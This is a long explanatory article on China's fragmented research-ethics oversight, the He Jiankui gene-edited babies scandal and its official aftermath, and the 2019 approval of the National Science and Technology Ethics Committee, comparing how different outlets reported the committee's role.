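# The founding of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee in 2019

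## How China oversaw research ethics before November 2018

The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (国家科技伦理委员会) guides and coordinates ethical oversight of scientific research in China. A Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved the plan for it in July 2019. The founding drew attention because China had never had a national committee of this kind, and because the approval came eight months after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

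By November 2018, China had regulated research ethics for two decades. Most of the rules concerned medicine, and several ministries wrote and enforced them.

### Ethics review at a hospital or university

In ethics review, a committee, usually at the researcher's own institution, examines a research project before the work may begin. *The Chinese Ethical Review System and its Compliance Mechanisms*, a report by Zhang, Zhang and Zhao for the EU-funded TRUST project on fair research partnerships, traces the idea in China to clinical pharmacologists of the 1980s. The first committees appeared at leading hospitals in the mid-1990s. In 1997 the health minister ordered medical research institutions to set them up, and in 1999 the drug regulator required one at every institution that ran clinical trials.

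By 2018 the main rulebook was the National Health and Family Planning Commission's *Measures for the Ethical Review of Biomedical Research Involving Humans* (涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法, 2016). The head of a project had to apply to the hospital's ethics committee with the research plan, any earlier animal data, the funding source and the consent form. The committee had to have at least seven members, drawn from biomedicine, ethics, law and sociology, and some had to be members of the public from outside the hospital. Its job was to weigh the risk to participants against the expected benefit, check that the consent form was complete and easy to follow, look for conflicts of interest, and consider whether the study might cause a public outcry.

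A hospital without an ethics committee could not do research on people. At least half of all the committee's members had to approve a study. The project leader then had to register it in a national database before starting, and at least two committee members followed it to check that the researchers kept to the plan.

The penalties were light. A hospital that still had no ethics committee after an official deadline faced a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about 4,500 US dollars). A researcher who began without approval faced an order to correct the violation, a warning or public criticism, and disciplinary action. Prosecution was possible only if the conduct was a crime under another law.

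Universities were less tightly regulated than hospitals. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes the Measures as covering "relevant research institutions" as well as hospitals, but the articles on scope and on the duty to form a committee name only medical and health institutions. For a biology department with no hospital attached, the pressure to get ethics review came mainly from funders and journals. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research, wanted a preliminary ethics review before a grant application and a full one after the award, as Zhang and colleagues report. Many journals asked for proof of approval. Some research institutes set up their own committees, as the Shanghai Institutes for Biological Sciences did in 2005, according to *Ethics Assessment in Different Countries*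 (Ming, Douglas and colleagues, 2015).

The surveys that Zhang and colleagues collected suggest that ethics review did not work well where it existed. One looked at 2,877 papers from top-grade hospitals in Fujian province and found that only 21.8% of the projects had passed ethics review. Of 23 committees affiliated to Huazhong University of Science and Technology, only six had a member with a background in ethics. Follow-up after approval was the weakest part of the system. These surveys were local, and the Fujian one predates the 2016 Measures, so they give only a rough idea of practice in 2018. In its *CURE committee report*, on work presented in 2009, the UK's Medical Research Council had also found "comparatively little inspection or review of compliance" in China.

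### Who set the rules

China divided responsibility by ministry. The health ministry supervised ethics review of medical research on people. It became the National Health and Family Planning Commission in 2013 and the National Health Commission in 2018. The Ministry of Science and Technology made research policy, allocated research money and wrote rules on genetic engineering and on handling human genetic material. The drug regulator oversaw clinical trials of drugs, including gene therapy products, and the agriculture ministry dealt with the safety of genetically modified crops.

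The health ministry's Medical Ethics Expert Committee, founded in 2000, studied major ethical questions, advised policymakers and guided similar committees in the provinces, while hospital committees carried out the reviews. Zhang and colleagues, writing after the 2016 Measures came out, concluded that no other ministry or cabinet institution had a permanent ethics committee and that China had none at the national level. They evidently meant that there was no national committee for science as a whole, since the health ministry's experts already worked nationwide within medicine.

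Ming and colleagues note that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research organisation directly under the State Council (China's cabinet), had a Science Ethics Committee from 1996. The committee's Chinese name uses the term for scientific morality (科学道德), and its main job was to supervise scientists' conduct. From 2011 it also held yearly seminars on subjects such as transgenic technology and stem cells.

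### One embryo-editing project and the rules it would have met

Germline editing changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that can be inherited. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) point out in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* that no Chinese law or regulation dealt with it directly before November 2018. The relevant provisions were scattered across documents from individual ministries. These documents are the lowest of three tiers, below laws passed by the National People's Congress and regulations made by the State Council.

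In 2015, Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited the gene involved in β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in embryos that could not have developed. According to Enkai Zhang's *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (2026), debate over the experiment prompted both the 2016 Measures and a set of safety rules from the science ministry in 2017.

The biologist would have needed to deal with at least these rules, which the table draws from Zou and colleagues, Enkai Zhang, Zhang and colleagues and the text of the 2016 Measures:

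| Stage of the project | Rules | Responsible body | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the embryos | Assisted reproduction measures, 2001 | Health ministry | An ethics committee at the clinic; informed consent; no trade in eggs or sperm |
| Keeping embryos in the laboratory | Embryonic stem cell guidelines, 2003 | Science and health ministries | An ethics committee at the institution; no growth beyond 14 days |
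| Involving the hospital and its patients | Ethics review Measures, 2016 | Health ministry | Committee approval and registration before the start |
| Editing the genes | Genetic engineering measures, 1993; biotechnology safety measures, 2017 | Science ministry | Grading by risk, with human gene editing in the highest class |
| Applying for public money | Grant requirements | National Natural Science Foundation | Preliminary ethics review, then a full one |

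The *Ethical Guidelines for Research on Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (人胚胎干细胞研究伦理指导原则) came closest to covering embryo editing. The science and health ministries sent them to provincial authorities with a joint notice dated 24 December 2003. In the English wording given in Wang's *The Moral Status of the Human Embryo in Chinese Stem Cell Research*, the guidelines allowed researchers to derive stem cells from spare embryos after fertility treatment. The ministries wrote the guidelines for stem cell work, as their title indicates, so an editing project that produced no stem cells arguably came under them only indirectly.

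Zou and colleagues read the 2003 guidelines as forbidding anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they add that a breach carried no specific charge or sentence. Other controls also had gaps. From 2009 the health ministry required approval before hospitals could offer high-risk treatments such as gene therapy, but this requirement did not extend to research. Enkai Zhang recounts that the ministry dropped it in 2015 as part of a wider cut in bureaucracy, and that the rules that replaced it in 2018 expressly left out gene therapy. The drug regulator had a role only if using the edited embryo counted as a drug trial.

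Two ministries, a funder and one or two local committees would each have had some oversight of the project, but none was clearly in charge of all of it. A careful researcher would have found that the work was prohibited, but the ethics rules themselves carried little penalty for anyone who ignored the prohibition or misled a hospital committee.

### A proposal for a national commission in 2017

Scientists had complained about this arrangement before the scandal. The Academic Divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which bring together its elected members, commissioned a study of ethics in the life sciences. In the resulting *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2017), Lin Qishui's task force proposed a permanent commission under the State Council.

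The task force said that some reviews had become formalities. Some researchers sought approval only after finishing their experiments, when they were about to publish. If a drug trial failed review at one Chinese institution, its foreign sponsor could look for another partner and try again. A single hospital committee might report to the health ministry, the drug regulator and the administration for traditional medicine, and nobody settled disputes when committees reached different verdicts. The task force gave no figures for how often any of this happened, so its account is best read as the judgement of experienced insiders.

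It also complained that the expert committees under the health authorities had no power to supervise hospital committees. The 2016 Measures had already required provincial experts to inspect and assess hospital committees, but the experts may not have done so in practice. Zou and colleagues cite Chen Yongchuan of the Army Medical University, who observed that the national and regional committees served only as policy advisers.

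The task force wanted the new commission to sit above the ministries and report directly to the State Council, based in either its legal office or its research centre. Research in fields such as stem cells took place in laboratories and hospitals that answered to several departments, and also in private organisations. Sub-commissions would cover subjects such as stem cells, synthetic biology, laboratory animals and food safety. Members would serve five-year terms and include scientists, doctors, lawyers, psychologists, administrators and representatives of social organisations. The commission would write common principles for ethics committees at every level, promote legislation and ensure it was enforced, and represent China in talks on international standards.

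This body had more power than an advisory panel, but it covered only bioethics, whereas the 2019 committee covered all of science and technology.

### The Party and government bodies behind such a decision

The State Council, where the task force wanted to put its commission, consists of the premier, the vice premiers, the ministers and other senior officials. When a problem involves several ministries, the State Council can create a coordinating body (议事协调机构) to align their work. The ministries keep their own powers, and one of them normally handles the body's daily business.

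China already had a similar arrangement for research policy, though Ming and colleagues call it an inter-agency mechanism. Six institutions, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, founded it in 2007 to promote honesty in research. Membership later grew to eleven, including the education, finance and health ministries, and the science ministry housed its office.

Major policy changes, however, come from the Communist Party. In March 2018 the Party reorganised its central bodies along with the government's. CGTN's *Xi holds first meeting of the central committee for deepening overall reform* reported that the Party turned a leading group on reform into a full commission, the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission (Reform Commission). Xi Jinping heads it, and his deputies in 2018 included the premier, Li Keqiang, according to Xinhua's *Xi presides over 1st meeting of central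 committee for deepening overall reform* (2018).

The Reform Commission approves plans and policy documents but does not pass laws. Two administrative offices, the general office of the Party's Central Committee and the general office of the State Council, often issue the documents it approves. A document they issue jointly carries the authority of both Party and government.

### The research-integrity policy of March 2018

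The Reform Commission passed a policy on research integrity at its first meeting, on 28 March 2018. The two general offices issued it about two months later as *Opinions on Further Strengthening Research Integrity* (关于进一步加强科研诚信建设的若干意见, 2018), and Xinhua's *中办 国办印发《关于进一步加强科研诚信建设的若干意见》* carried the full text on 30 May.

The policy is about cheating. It forbids scientists to plagiarise, fabricate or alter data, buy papers or use ghostwriters, invent peer reviewers, or obtain grants by fraud. Researchers must sign pledges of honesty when they apply for public projects. Serious offenders can lose their grants, prizes and degrees, and they remain liable for life. *China issues tough rules to curb academic fraud* (Zhang Zhihao and Zhang Yangfei, 2018), published in China Daily, described the policy in the same terms.

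The 2018 policy does not use 伦理, the usual Chinese word for ethics. The nearest expression is "scientific morality", which appears in a sentence requiring researchers to respect its norms and then addressing plagiarism and false data. The policy does not mention consent, risk to participants or the work of ethics committees. The 2016 Measures, by contrast, made respect for research integrity a condition for approving a medical study. A scientist who edited embryos for a pregnancy and reported every step truthfully would not have committed any of the offences that the 2018 policy lists by name.

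The policy strengthened the Ministry of Science and Technology by putting it in charge of coordinating integrity work across the natural sciences. It gave the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences the same role in philosophy and the social sciences. It also required the ministry to work with the education ministry, the National Health Commission and other bodies to draw up common rules for investigations, and to organise joint inquiries into major cases.

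## The gene-edited babies and the official response up to July 2019

In 2018 a researcher in Shenzhen did what China's 2003 stem cell guidelines prohibited, and started pregnancies with edited embryos.

### The experiment and its announcement

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology and had stakes in several genetics companies. In June 2016 he assembled a team that included members from abroad, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). Between March 2017 and November 2018 the team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team found the couples through a volunteer group for people with HIV. The team offered them fertility treatment, supportive care and daily allowances worth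 about 40,000 dollars, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*.

The team targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein on immune cells that HIV uses to infect them. They fertilised the women's eggs in the laboratory and added CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable the gene. He Jiankui called this "gene surgery" and said it "removed the doorway through which HIV enters to infect people", as quoted in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. Doctors then transferred edited embryos to the women. Two became pregnant, one couple withdrew and the other five did not conceive. The first pregnancy produced twin girls, whom He Jiankui called Lulu and Nana.

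He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube on 25 November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He disclosed the second pregnancy at the summit. People's Daily Online, one of China's main official news sites, at first celebrated "a historical breakthrough". Chen and colleagues report that it deleted the story as criticism spread.

### The medical and ethical objections

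The embryos had no disease to treat, and the couples did not need gene editing to have children without HIV. Clinics can remove the virus by washing a man's sperm before fertilisation, as He Jiankui's team did. At best, the editing would have protected the girls against infection later in life. Braun and Meacham (2019), in *The trust game*, place this use of editing in a grey zone between therapy and enhancement.

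He Jiankui's own data suggested that the editing had not worked as planned. Neither girl had the 32-base-pair deletion in CCR5 that the team wanted, and both had unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA. The girls could pass these changes on to their children. Chen and colleagues conclude that the procedure exposed the twins and their descendants to foreseeable risks without any obvious medical benefit.

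In 2015, the organisers of the first international summit on gene editing had called it irresponsible to use germline editing in patients before researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. He Jiankui went ahead although neither condition had been met.

He also had a financial interest in the field, since two of the companies in which he held shares did genetic testing. Chen and colleagues say that he concealed his business interests from the couples and declared no competing interests in an article on the ethics of germline editing, which the journal later retracted.

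### How the project got past the checks

A hospital ethics committee should have been the first safeguard. Two days after the announcement, a hospital linked to the research suggested that someone had forged its approval, according to the Reuters report *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* (Shepherd and Ruwitch, 2018). Government investigators later agreed that the certificate was fake. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (Liao, Ma and Lei, 2023) also blames the institutions, saying that neither the university nor the hospital effectively reviewed the project beforehand or supervised it afterwards. It describes the hospital as having approved the research, which is hard to reconcile with a forgery. Whether or not the hospital gave its approval, there is no sign that a competent committee weighed the risks to the children.

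The team did not enter the project in the public Chinese Clinical Trial Registry until 8 November 2018, about 20 months after recruitment began and 17 days before the YouTube announcement.

The team also had to get around fertility treatment rules that barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so healthy people took the blood tests in the volunteers' place. The need for this deception suggests that the clinic's routine screening still worked to some extent, although it relied on the person giving blood being the patient.

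The couples' consent was doubtful too. The form described the project as "AIDS Vaccine Research". It mentioned that the editing might hit the wrong part of the genome, but did not explain what this could mean for a child. The team also did not tell the couples that other methods could prevent infection. Lei, one of the Chinese ethicists who later advised the government on its review rules, compares the form to a business contract that protected the researchers and their institutions from legal claims.

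The consent form did name the risk of unintended edits, and one couple was able to leave. But Chen and colleagues point out that people with HIV face discrimination in work and insurance, which may have made them unusually willing to accept an offer to spare their children the same treatment. According to BioNews, bioethicists judged the consent invalid. The failure to mention alternatives is probably the most serious defect, because a couple who thought editing was the only way to protect a baby could not make a sensible choice.

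Many people outside the clinic knew about the project or suspected it. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui had hired, told the journal Science that the "circle of trust" included about five dozen people. Liao and colleagues name three American scientists among those who knew:

- Michael Deem of Rice University, his doctoral supervisor, was present when He Jiankui explained the trial to couples.
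- Stephen Quake, his postdoctoral supervisor, knew of the work and, in their account, did not intervene.
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, congratulated him but said that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this".

Ferrell's estimate includes both people who knew and people who only suspected, so we can't tell from it how many could have raised a clear alarm. Still, it makes it hard to see the project as one man's secret. The Harvard geneticist George Church said that He Jiankui had "an awful lot of company" for someone people were calling a rogue.

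### The Guangdong investigation

Guangdong province, which includes Shenzhen, appointed a team to investigate. Xinhua published its preliminary findings on 21 January 2019. The investigators confirmed the fake certificate, the substituted blood tests and the two pregnancies. They said that He Jiankui had raised the money and organised the researchers himself, had deliberately avoided supervision, and had acted for personal fame and gain. They also said he had used techniques with no guarantee of safety or effectiveness, for a purpose that Chinese regulations explicitly banned.

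Officials promised to punish him and the other people and organisations involved, and to refer suspected crimes to the police. They also promised medical observation for the twins and the woman who was still pregnant. The university ended his contract the same day. The National Health Commission said in *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) that the experiment seriously offended the country's laws, regulations and ethics. Late that evening, the Ministry of Science and Technology said it would work with others to improve the law and the system of ethics review.

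The investigators put most of the blame on one dishonest scientist. Chen and colleagues think this is too narrow. They note that He Jiankui had received generous support from central and local government, had a place in the state's Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and had appeared in a 2017 state television series about China's scientific achievements. In their view, permissive rules and the pressure to be first in the world encouraged him.

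Good evidence supports both accounts. He Jiankui deceived people, and stricter review on paper might not have stopped him. But the project ran for more than a year and a half without any authority intervening, so it is hard to blame the whole failure on forgery.

Besides the stem cell guidelines, the health ministry's ethical principles for assisted reproduction prohibited genetically modifying eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* (Xue and Shang, 2022). Violating these documents carried little penalty, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice. It sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. A year later China amended its criminal law to make implanting edited embryos a separate crime.

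### Condemnation and calls for a national body

Chinese scientists had condemned the experiment well before the investigators reported. Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment* translates a statement on the social media site Weibo in which 122 of them called it "crazy". Most worked at Chinese universities and institutes, and some at foreign ones such as Stanford and MIT. They objected that the ethics approval was inadequate, that scientists still disputed the accuracy of CRISPR, and that irreversible changes would enter the human gene pool. They also called the experiment a blow to the reputation of Chinese science and unfair to colleagues who followed the rules. They asked regulators to legislate on gene editing, investigate fully and publish the results.

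The government responded similarly. A vice-minister of science and technology called the affair "shocking and unacceptable" and said it blatantly violated Chinese laws and regulations, according to a Chinese broadcast report of 29 November that Braun and Meacham quote.

In a survey Sun Yat-sen University published in 2019, more than 60% of the Chinese public supported editing genes to treat adults and children, while nearly 70% opposed it for purposes such as raising intelligence. The government therefore had reason to seek tighter control of a technology it still wanted to develop.

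On 24 December 2018, Huang Jiefu, a former vice-minister of health, said that he and other experts had suggested a national ethics committee and that the top leadership had responded positively. By his account, the idea had reached the leadership within a month of the scandal. *Country considering medical ethics panel* (Wang, 2018), published in China Daily, reported that Huang wanted a high-level body with the authority to inspect life science research. Its members would include doctors, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public, none with a direct interest in the projects under inspection. Huang said many hospital committees were too loosely organised to judge highly risky trials. His proposal was close to the later committee, but it covered only the life sciences.

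### What four ethicists proposed in May 2019

On 9 May 2019 *Nature* published "Reboot ethics governance in China", a commentary by four Chinese ethics scholars. Lei Ruipeng of Huazhong University of Science and Technology was the first author. The others included Qiu Renzong, one of China's best-known bioethicists, and Zhai Xiaomei, who had long experience of official ethics committees. The four scholars described oversight as weak and fragmented, and criticised a scientific culture that rewarded quick success.

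Their six proposals appear in Wang (2019), in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, an article from Lei's university:

1. **Regulation.** Government departments should work with scientists and bioethicists to write ethical rules before researchers develop or apply technologies such as gene editing, stem cells and mitochondrial transfer.
2. **Registration.** A national register, open to the public, should hold the research plan, the ethics review and approval, and details of the researchers and institutions for each clinical trial of these technologies.
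3. **Monitoring.** The National Health Commission should supervise every gene-editing centre and fertility clinic, public or private, checking ethics approval and consent. All their staff should receive ethics training.
4. **Information.** The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences should provide institutions with the relevant rules and suitable consent procedures, and give possible volunteers a source to consult.
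5. **Education.** Science and medical students, researchers and journalists who cover science should study bioethics.
6. **Discrimination.** The government should act against prejudice towards disabled people, including the idea that some of them are genetically inferior.

The proposals also included severe penalties and common codes of conduct to replace the division of oversight among ministries, according to Scientific American's *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine*. The codes would have covered fields beyond genetics, such as nanotechnology and neurotechnology.

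The second and third proposals address the He Jiankui case most directly. An inspector who compared a clinic's papers with the hospital committee's records could have discovered the forgery. An open register would have given outsiders something to check, if researchers had to use it before recruiting anyone. The proposal on discrimination concerns the social attitudes that might shape which traits parents and doctors choose to edit.

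The authors did not call for a permanent ban on heritable editing. Zou and colleagues note that they discussed 11 conditions for its clinical use, including repeated assessment of the risks and benefits to health and society. The six proposals give the main supervisory job to an existing ministry-level body, the National Health Commission, and do not include a new national ethics committee.

### Draft rules and legal changes from February to May 2019

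Lei recalls that the National Health Commission began revising the 2016 ethics review Measures within a couple of months of the announcement. On 26 February 2019, the Commission published draft rules on the clinical use of new biomedical technologies. paNOW's *China drafts rules on biotech after gene-editing scandal* (2019) presented them as a response to the case. The draft had 63 articles and was open for comment until 27 March, according to LexisNexis' *NHC Seeks Comments on Administrative Regulations for the Clinical Application* (2019).

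According to Peng and colleagues, the draft would have sorted technologies into low, medium and high risk, with gene editing in the highest group. A project would have needed a scientific review, an ethical review and then government approval before clinical research could start. The National Health Commission would have overseen high-risk research, and work that raised major ethical concerns could not have gone ahead.

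Under these rules, a forged hospital certificate would no longer have been enough, because the researcher would also have needed government permission. A researcher who hid the whole project could still have avoided applying, so the rules would also have depended on inspection. The rules took years to become binding. The State Council issued a regulation on new biomedical technologies in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the bilingual edition from Peking Union Medical College Hospital (2026).

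In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology also published a draft regulation on the safety of biotechnology research and development. It covered serious breaches of social ethics as well as bioterrorism and accidental hazards. The two ministries' separate drafts maintained the split between clinical medicine and other biological research.

On 5 March the health news site STAT reported that China was creating a powerful national medical ethics committee. ASCP's *China Creating New Committee To Oversee Clinical Trials Following “CRISPR Babies” Experiment* (2019), a digest by an American pathology society, summarised the story. The committee STAT described was for medical research and is distinct from the broader National Science and Technology Ethics Committee.

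The health authorities' older expert committee adds to the confusion. Zhang, in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, calls Zhai the director of a "National Medical Ethics Committee" as early as 2015. In August 2019, after the July approval, China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) still called her deputy director of the National Health Commission's medical ethics experts. The medical committee therefore already existed while the new national one was being planned.

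China next revised its draft civil code, the general law on private rights. Zhang (2019) reported in *Draft laws for ethical science handed up* that legislators received the revised draft on 20 April, with a new clause on medical and scientific research involving human genes and embryos. The clause would require researchers to follow the relevant laws and regulations, and forbid them to endanger people's health or violate ethical norms. It was in the section on personality rights, which protects interests such as life, health and dignity. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that researchers who broke it could face civil liability. The clause did not itself say which experiments were illegal, so much still depended on other rules.

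On 28 May Premier Li Keqiang signed a regulation on human genetic resources, which controls how Chinese and foreign institutions use genetic material from China and sets administrative penalties for violations. The science ministry had submitted a draft in January 2016, almost three years before the scandal, so He Jiankui's experiment cannot have been the original reason for it. The regulation was the only one of these legal measures that the government had issued in final form when the Reform Commission met in July.

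## The approval of July 2019 and how it was reported

### The ninth meeting and the founding plan

Xi Jinping chaired the ninth meeting of the Reform Commission on 24 July 2019. The senior Party leaders Li Keqiang, Wang Huning and Han Zheng attended as the commission's deputy heads, according to Xinhua's *Xi presides over 9th meeting of central committee for deepening overall reform* (2019). Officials from Party and government departments also attended. Xi spoke about reform in general, urging members to overcome resistance from vested interests and warning them against complacency, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for commitment to deepening reform* (2019).

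The members approved eleven documents that afternoon. The first on the list was the founding plan (国家科技伦理委员会组建方案), which sets out how to form the committee. The other ten dealt with:

- intellectual property
- traditional Chinese medicine
- rural infrastructure
- national culture parks
- land use
- control of the internet
- regional medical centres
- links between industry and education
- a "pilot demonstration area" in Shenzhen, the city where He Jiankui had worked
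- a trade zone in Qingdao

The members had so many documents to approve that they were probably confirming texts officials had already negotiated. The founding plan's position at the top of the list may not mean much, although a local Chinese newspaper put it in a headline the next day.

Xinhua's full Chinese report has three sentences about the plan. In substance, they are:

1. Ethics in science and technology is a set of values that all scientific and technological work must respect.
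2. The purpose of the committee is to strengthen overall standard-setting, guidance and coordination (加强统筹规范和指导协调), and to promote a system of ethics governance that covers every field and is clear, orderly and consistent.
3. There is an urgent need for better rules and governance mechanisms, stronger ethics supervision, and more detailed laws and ethics review rules, so as to regulate scientific research of every kind.

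Xinhua did not report who would sit on the committee, who would run its office, whom it would answer to or when it would start. Xinhua also did not report whether the committee could inspect a laboratory or punish anyone. The passage does not mention He Jiankui or gene editing, or single out any field of science. Artificial intelligence appears elsewhere in the report, but only as a tool for the regional medical centres.

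The government does not appear to have ever published the plan itself. Four weeks after the meeting, China Daily wrote that details "have not been released". Journalists therefore had only the short official summary and the opinions of experts to work from, and some had even less because the English versions of the summary left things out.

### How the reports differed

Xinhua's English report reduced the three sentences to one, which called for better rules, management mechanisms and supervision of ethics. It omitted the statement of the committee's purpose, which included the words "guidance" and "coordination". China Daily's bilingual version omitted that statement from both the English and the Chinese. China Daily's report of 25 July was fuller, but it described a "governance system for science and technology", whereas the Chinese text refers to a governance system for the *ethics* of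 science and technology. An English reader could have concluded that the committee would help to run Chinese science.

China Daily covered the subject again on 31 July in *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019), a short item in a column explaining Chinese terms in the news, and on 22 August in an article quoting experts. *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal* (Jia, 2019), a news story for *Nature*, was the first detailed report for scientists abroad. BioNews drew on it, and BioEdge's *China vows research oversight after gene-editing scandal* repeated much of its wording. Short notices also appeared in BioCentury's *China to implement ethics committee*, written for the biotechnology industry, and in Research Professional News, which covers research policy.

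| Date in 2019 | Report | Role of the committee | Field | Mention of He Jiankui's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Xinhua (English) | None given | Science and technology | None |
| 25 July | China Daily | To promote a more comprehensive and coordinated governance system | Science and technology | None |
| 31 July | China Daily | To improve regulations, strengthen ethical supervision and guide research | All science and technology | None |
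| 8 August | Jia | To "advise the government on research-ethics regulations" | Research | In the headline and opening |
| 12 August | BioCentury | To improve rules, management mechanisms and supervision | Science and technology | Only in the title of a related story |
| August | BioNews | To advise the government | Research | As the cause of the decision |
| August | BioEdge | To advise policymakers | Research | In the headline |
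| 22 August | China Daily | To promote supervision and regulation, including legislation | Science and technology | As a recent example of ethical violations |
| No date given | Research Professional News | To give advice | Human genome technologies | As the event that came before the decision |

Some of these differences are easy to explain. BioCentury presented the general call for better rules and supervision as the committee's purpose. Research Professional News limited the committee to human genome technologies, although nothing in the official text supports that limit and the same short notice quoted the official aim of a comprehensive system. The narrower subject probably came from the scandal.

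The description of the committee as advisory is less well supported than its use by four outlets suggests. BioNews and BioEdge were both following *Nature*, and Research Professional News got the committee's field wrong in the same sentence that called it advisory. Jia attributed the language about coordination to Chinese media, but gave no source in the opening paragraphs for describing the committee as an adviser.

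### Advice, coordination and supervision

These words describe quite different powers. The difference would matter for a university laboratory that wants to edit human embryos and has no hospital attached, a case the 2016 Measures did not clearly cover.

An advisory body could study the problem and recommend that the government extend the rules, but it could not make anyone act on the recommendation. A coordinating body could get the National Health Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology to agree on which of them was responsible for the laboratory, and check later that the new rule had appeared. The ministries would still issue and enforce the rule. A supervisory body with enough staff and legal powers could ask the laboratory for its records, send inspectors and stop the experiment.

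The official wording best fits a coordinating body, since the statement of purpose is mostly about bringing separate rules and institutions into line. It also mentions guidance, which is stronger than advice because a body that guides sets a direction for others to follow. Such a committee would presumably advise the government as well, so *Nature*'s description was more incomplete than wrong.

China Daily's emphasis on supervision also had some basis, because the official summary called for stronger ethics supervision. But that call comes after the statement of purpose, in a Chinese sentence with no subject. The summary does not assign the task to the committee, so the existing ministries could have carried it out. The unpublished plan may have given the committee powers of inspection, but there was no public evidence of this in 2019.

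Later official terms support the reading that the committee was a coordinating body. BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines* gives its status until 2023 as an "advisory and coordinating organ" of the State Council. This translation also helps explain why foreign reporters found the word "advisory" natural. The confusion lasted, however, and the Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* later described a national committee set up to "guide and supervise" bioethics across the country.

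A coordinating body can still have considerable influence. Ministries that might ignore a panel of professors would find it harder to ignore a committee whose founding plan Xi and the premier had approved.

### What Chinese experts expected

Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist who advised the National Health Commission, told China Daily in August that government departments had different ethics rules and standards, which left loopholes in the supervision of many research projects. She thought the rapid growth of the life sciences and artificial intelligence had made it urgent to have a body responsible for all fields. She named brain science and artificial intelligence as high-risk technologies that could affect the future of humanity. She therefore expected the committee to deal with much more than medicine, as the official summary also indicated.

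She also suggested that it might work like national ethics committees in the United States and Britain, which she described as supervising controversial technologies. This comparison leaves the committee's powers unclear, because American presidential bioethics commissions have given advice, while the British body that licenses embryo research is a regulator with legal powers. Zhai said that much detailed work would remain after the committee was set up.

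That summer, the ethicists Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019) proposed in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* that scientists get approval from three ethics committees before starting any project that used an emerging biotechnology: one at the institution, one for the province or city, and a national one. This would have been slower than review by a single hospital committee, and they did not estimate how many projects it would cover or how long approval would take. The official summary gave the new committee no role in approving individual projects.

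They argued for such caution because nobody could yet reliably estimate the risks. Even if the edited twins never caught HIV, doctors could not be sure that the editing had protected them, or know how it might affect the girls' own children. Parents could not give proper consent with such poor information. The three authors had a related worry about medical artificial intelligence, where systems that learn from past records may build racist or sexist assumptions into their predictions. They also wanted researchers to publish early and negative results. He Jiankui claimed to have done many animal experiments but never published them, and the authors thought that publication would have alerted colleagues to where his work was going.

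Qiu Renzong, one of the three authors, described a more modest role when Jia interviewed him for *Nature*. He said the committee could reduce the fragmentation of biomedical rules across ministries, identify loopholes in enforcement and advise the government on suitable punishments. An advisory or coordinating body could do all of this without reviewing individual projects. Qiu may have lowered his expectations after the official summary came out, though a short news quotation is weak evidence for that.

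Huang Song, vice-president of the National Institute of Biological Sciences in Beijing, told China Daily that he hoped for uniform ethical standards and that the rules should specify the responsibilities of everyone involved in a project, "so all culprits get their due punishment". The Guangdong investigators had put most of the blame for the gene-edited babies on one man. Clearer duties would make it easier to also hold hospitals, universities and collaborators responsible.

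Zhai and her co-authors argued, however, that no generic set of regulations could cover every new biotechnology, because each has its own legal, ethical and safety problems. Gene editing, for example, can affect future generations, while synthetic biology might be used to create a virus that resists vaccines. Common principles with separate rules for each technology would be one way to reconcile this objection with uniform standards, and the official summary included calls for both consistency and more detailed rules.

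Qin Chuan, president of the Chinese Association for Laboratory Animal Sciences, gave the main warning against going too far. She supported better supervision to protect animals used in drug research, but said it was important "not to impose unnecessarily stringent ethical standards". She said researchers should in principle use lower animals where they can, but mice may not be suitable for some brain studies, which then need higher mammals. Qin represented a field that depends on animal experiments, so she had an obvious interest in keeping the rules workable. Her example is still fair, because a uniform rule in favour of lower animals could block a study that only makes sense in a higher one.

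### Whether the scandal prompted the founding

Jia wrote only that the decision came less than a year after the He Jiankui scandal, while BioNews wrote that the international furore over him had "prompted" it. The causal claim is plausible, but none of the reports quoted an official who gave the scandal as the reason.

Later writers made the same connection. Lei lists the committee's founding among China's responses to the regulatory gaps that He Jiankui exposed. Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) begins its account of the new ethics rules with the gene-edited babies. Lei's view carries more weight because she advised on the revised review rules.

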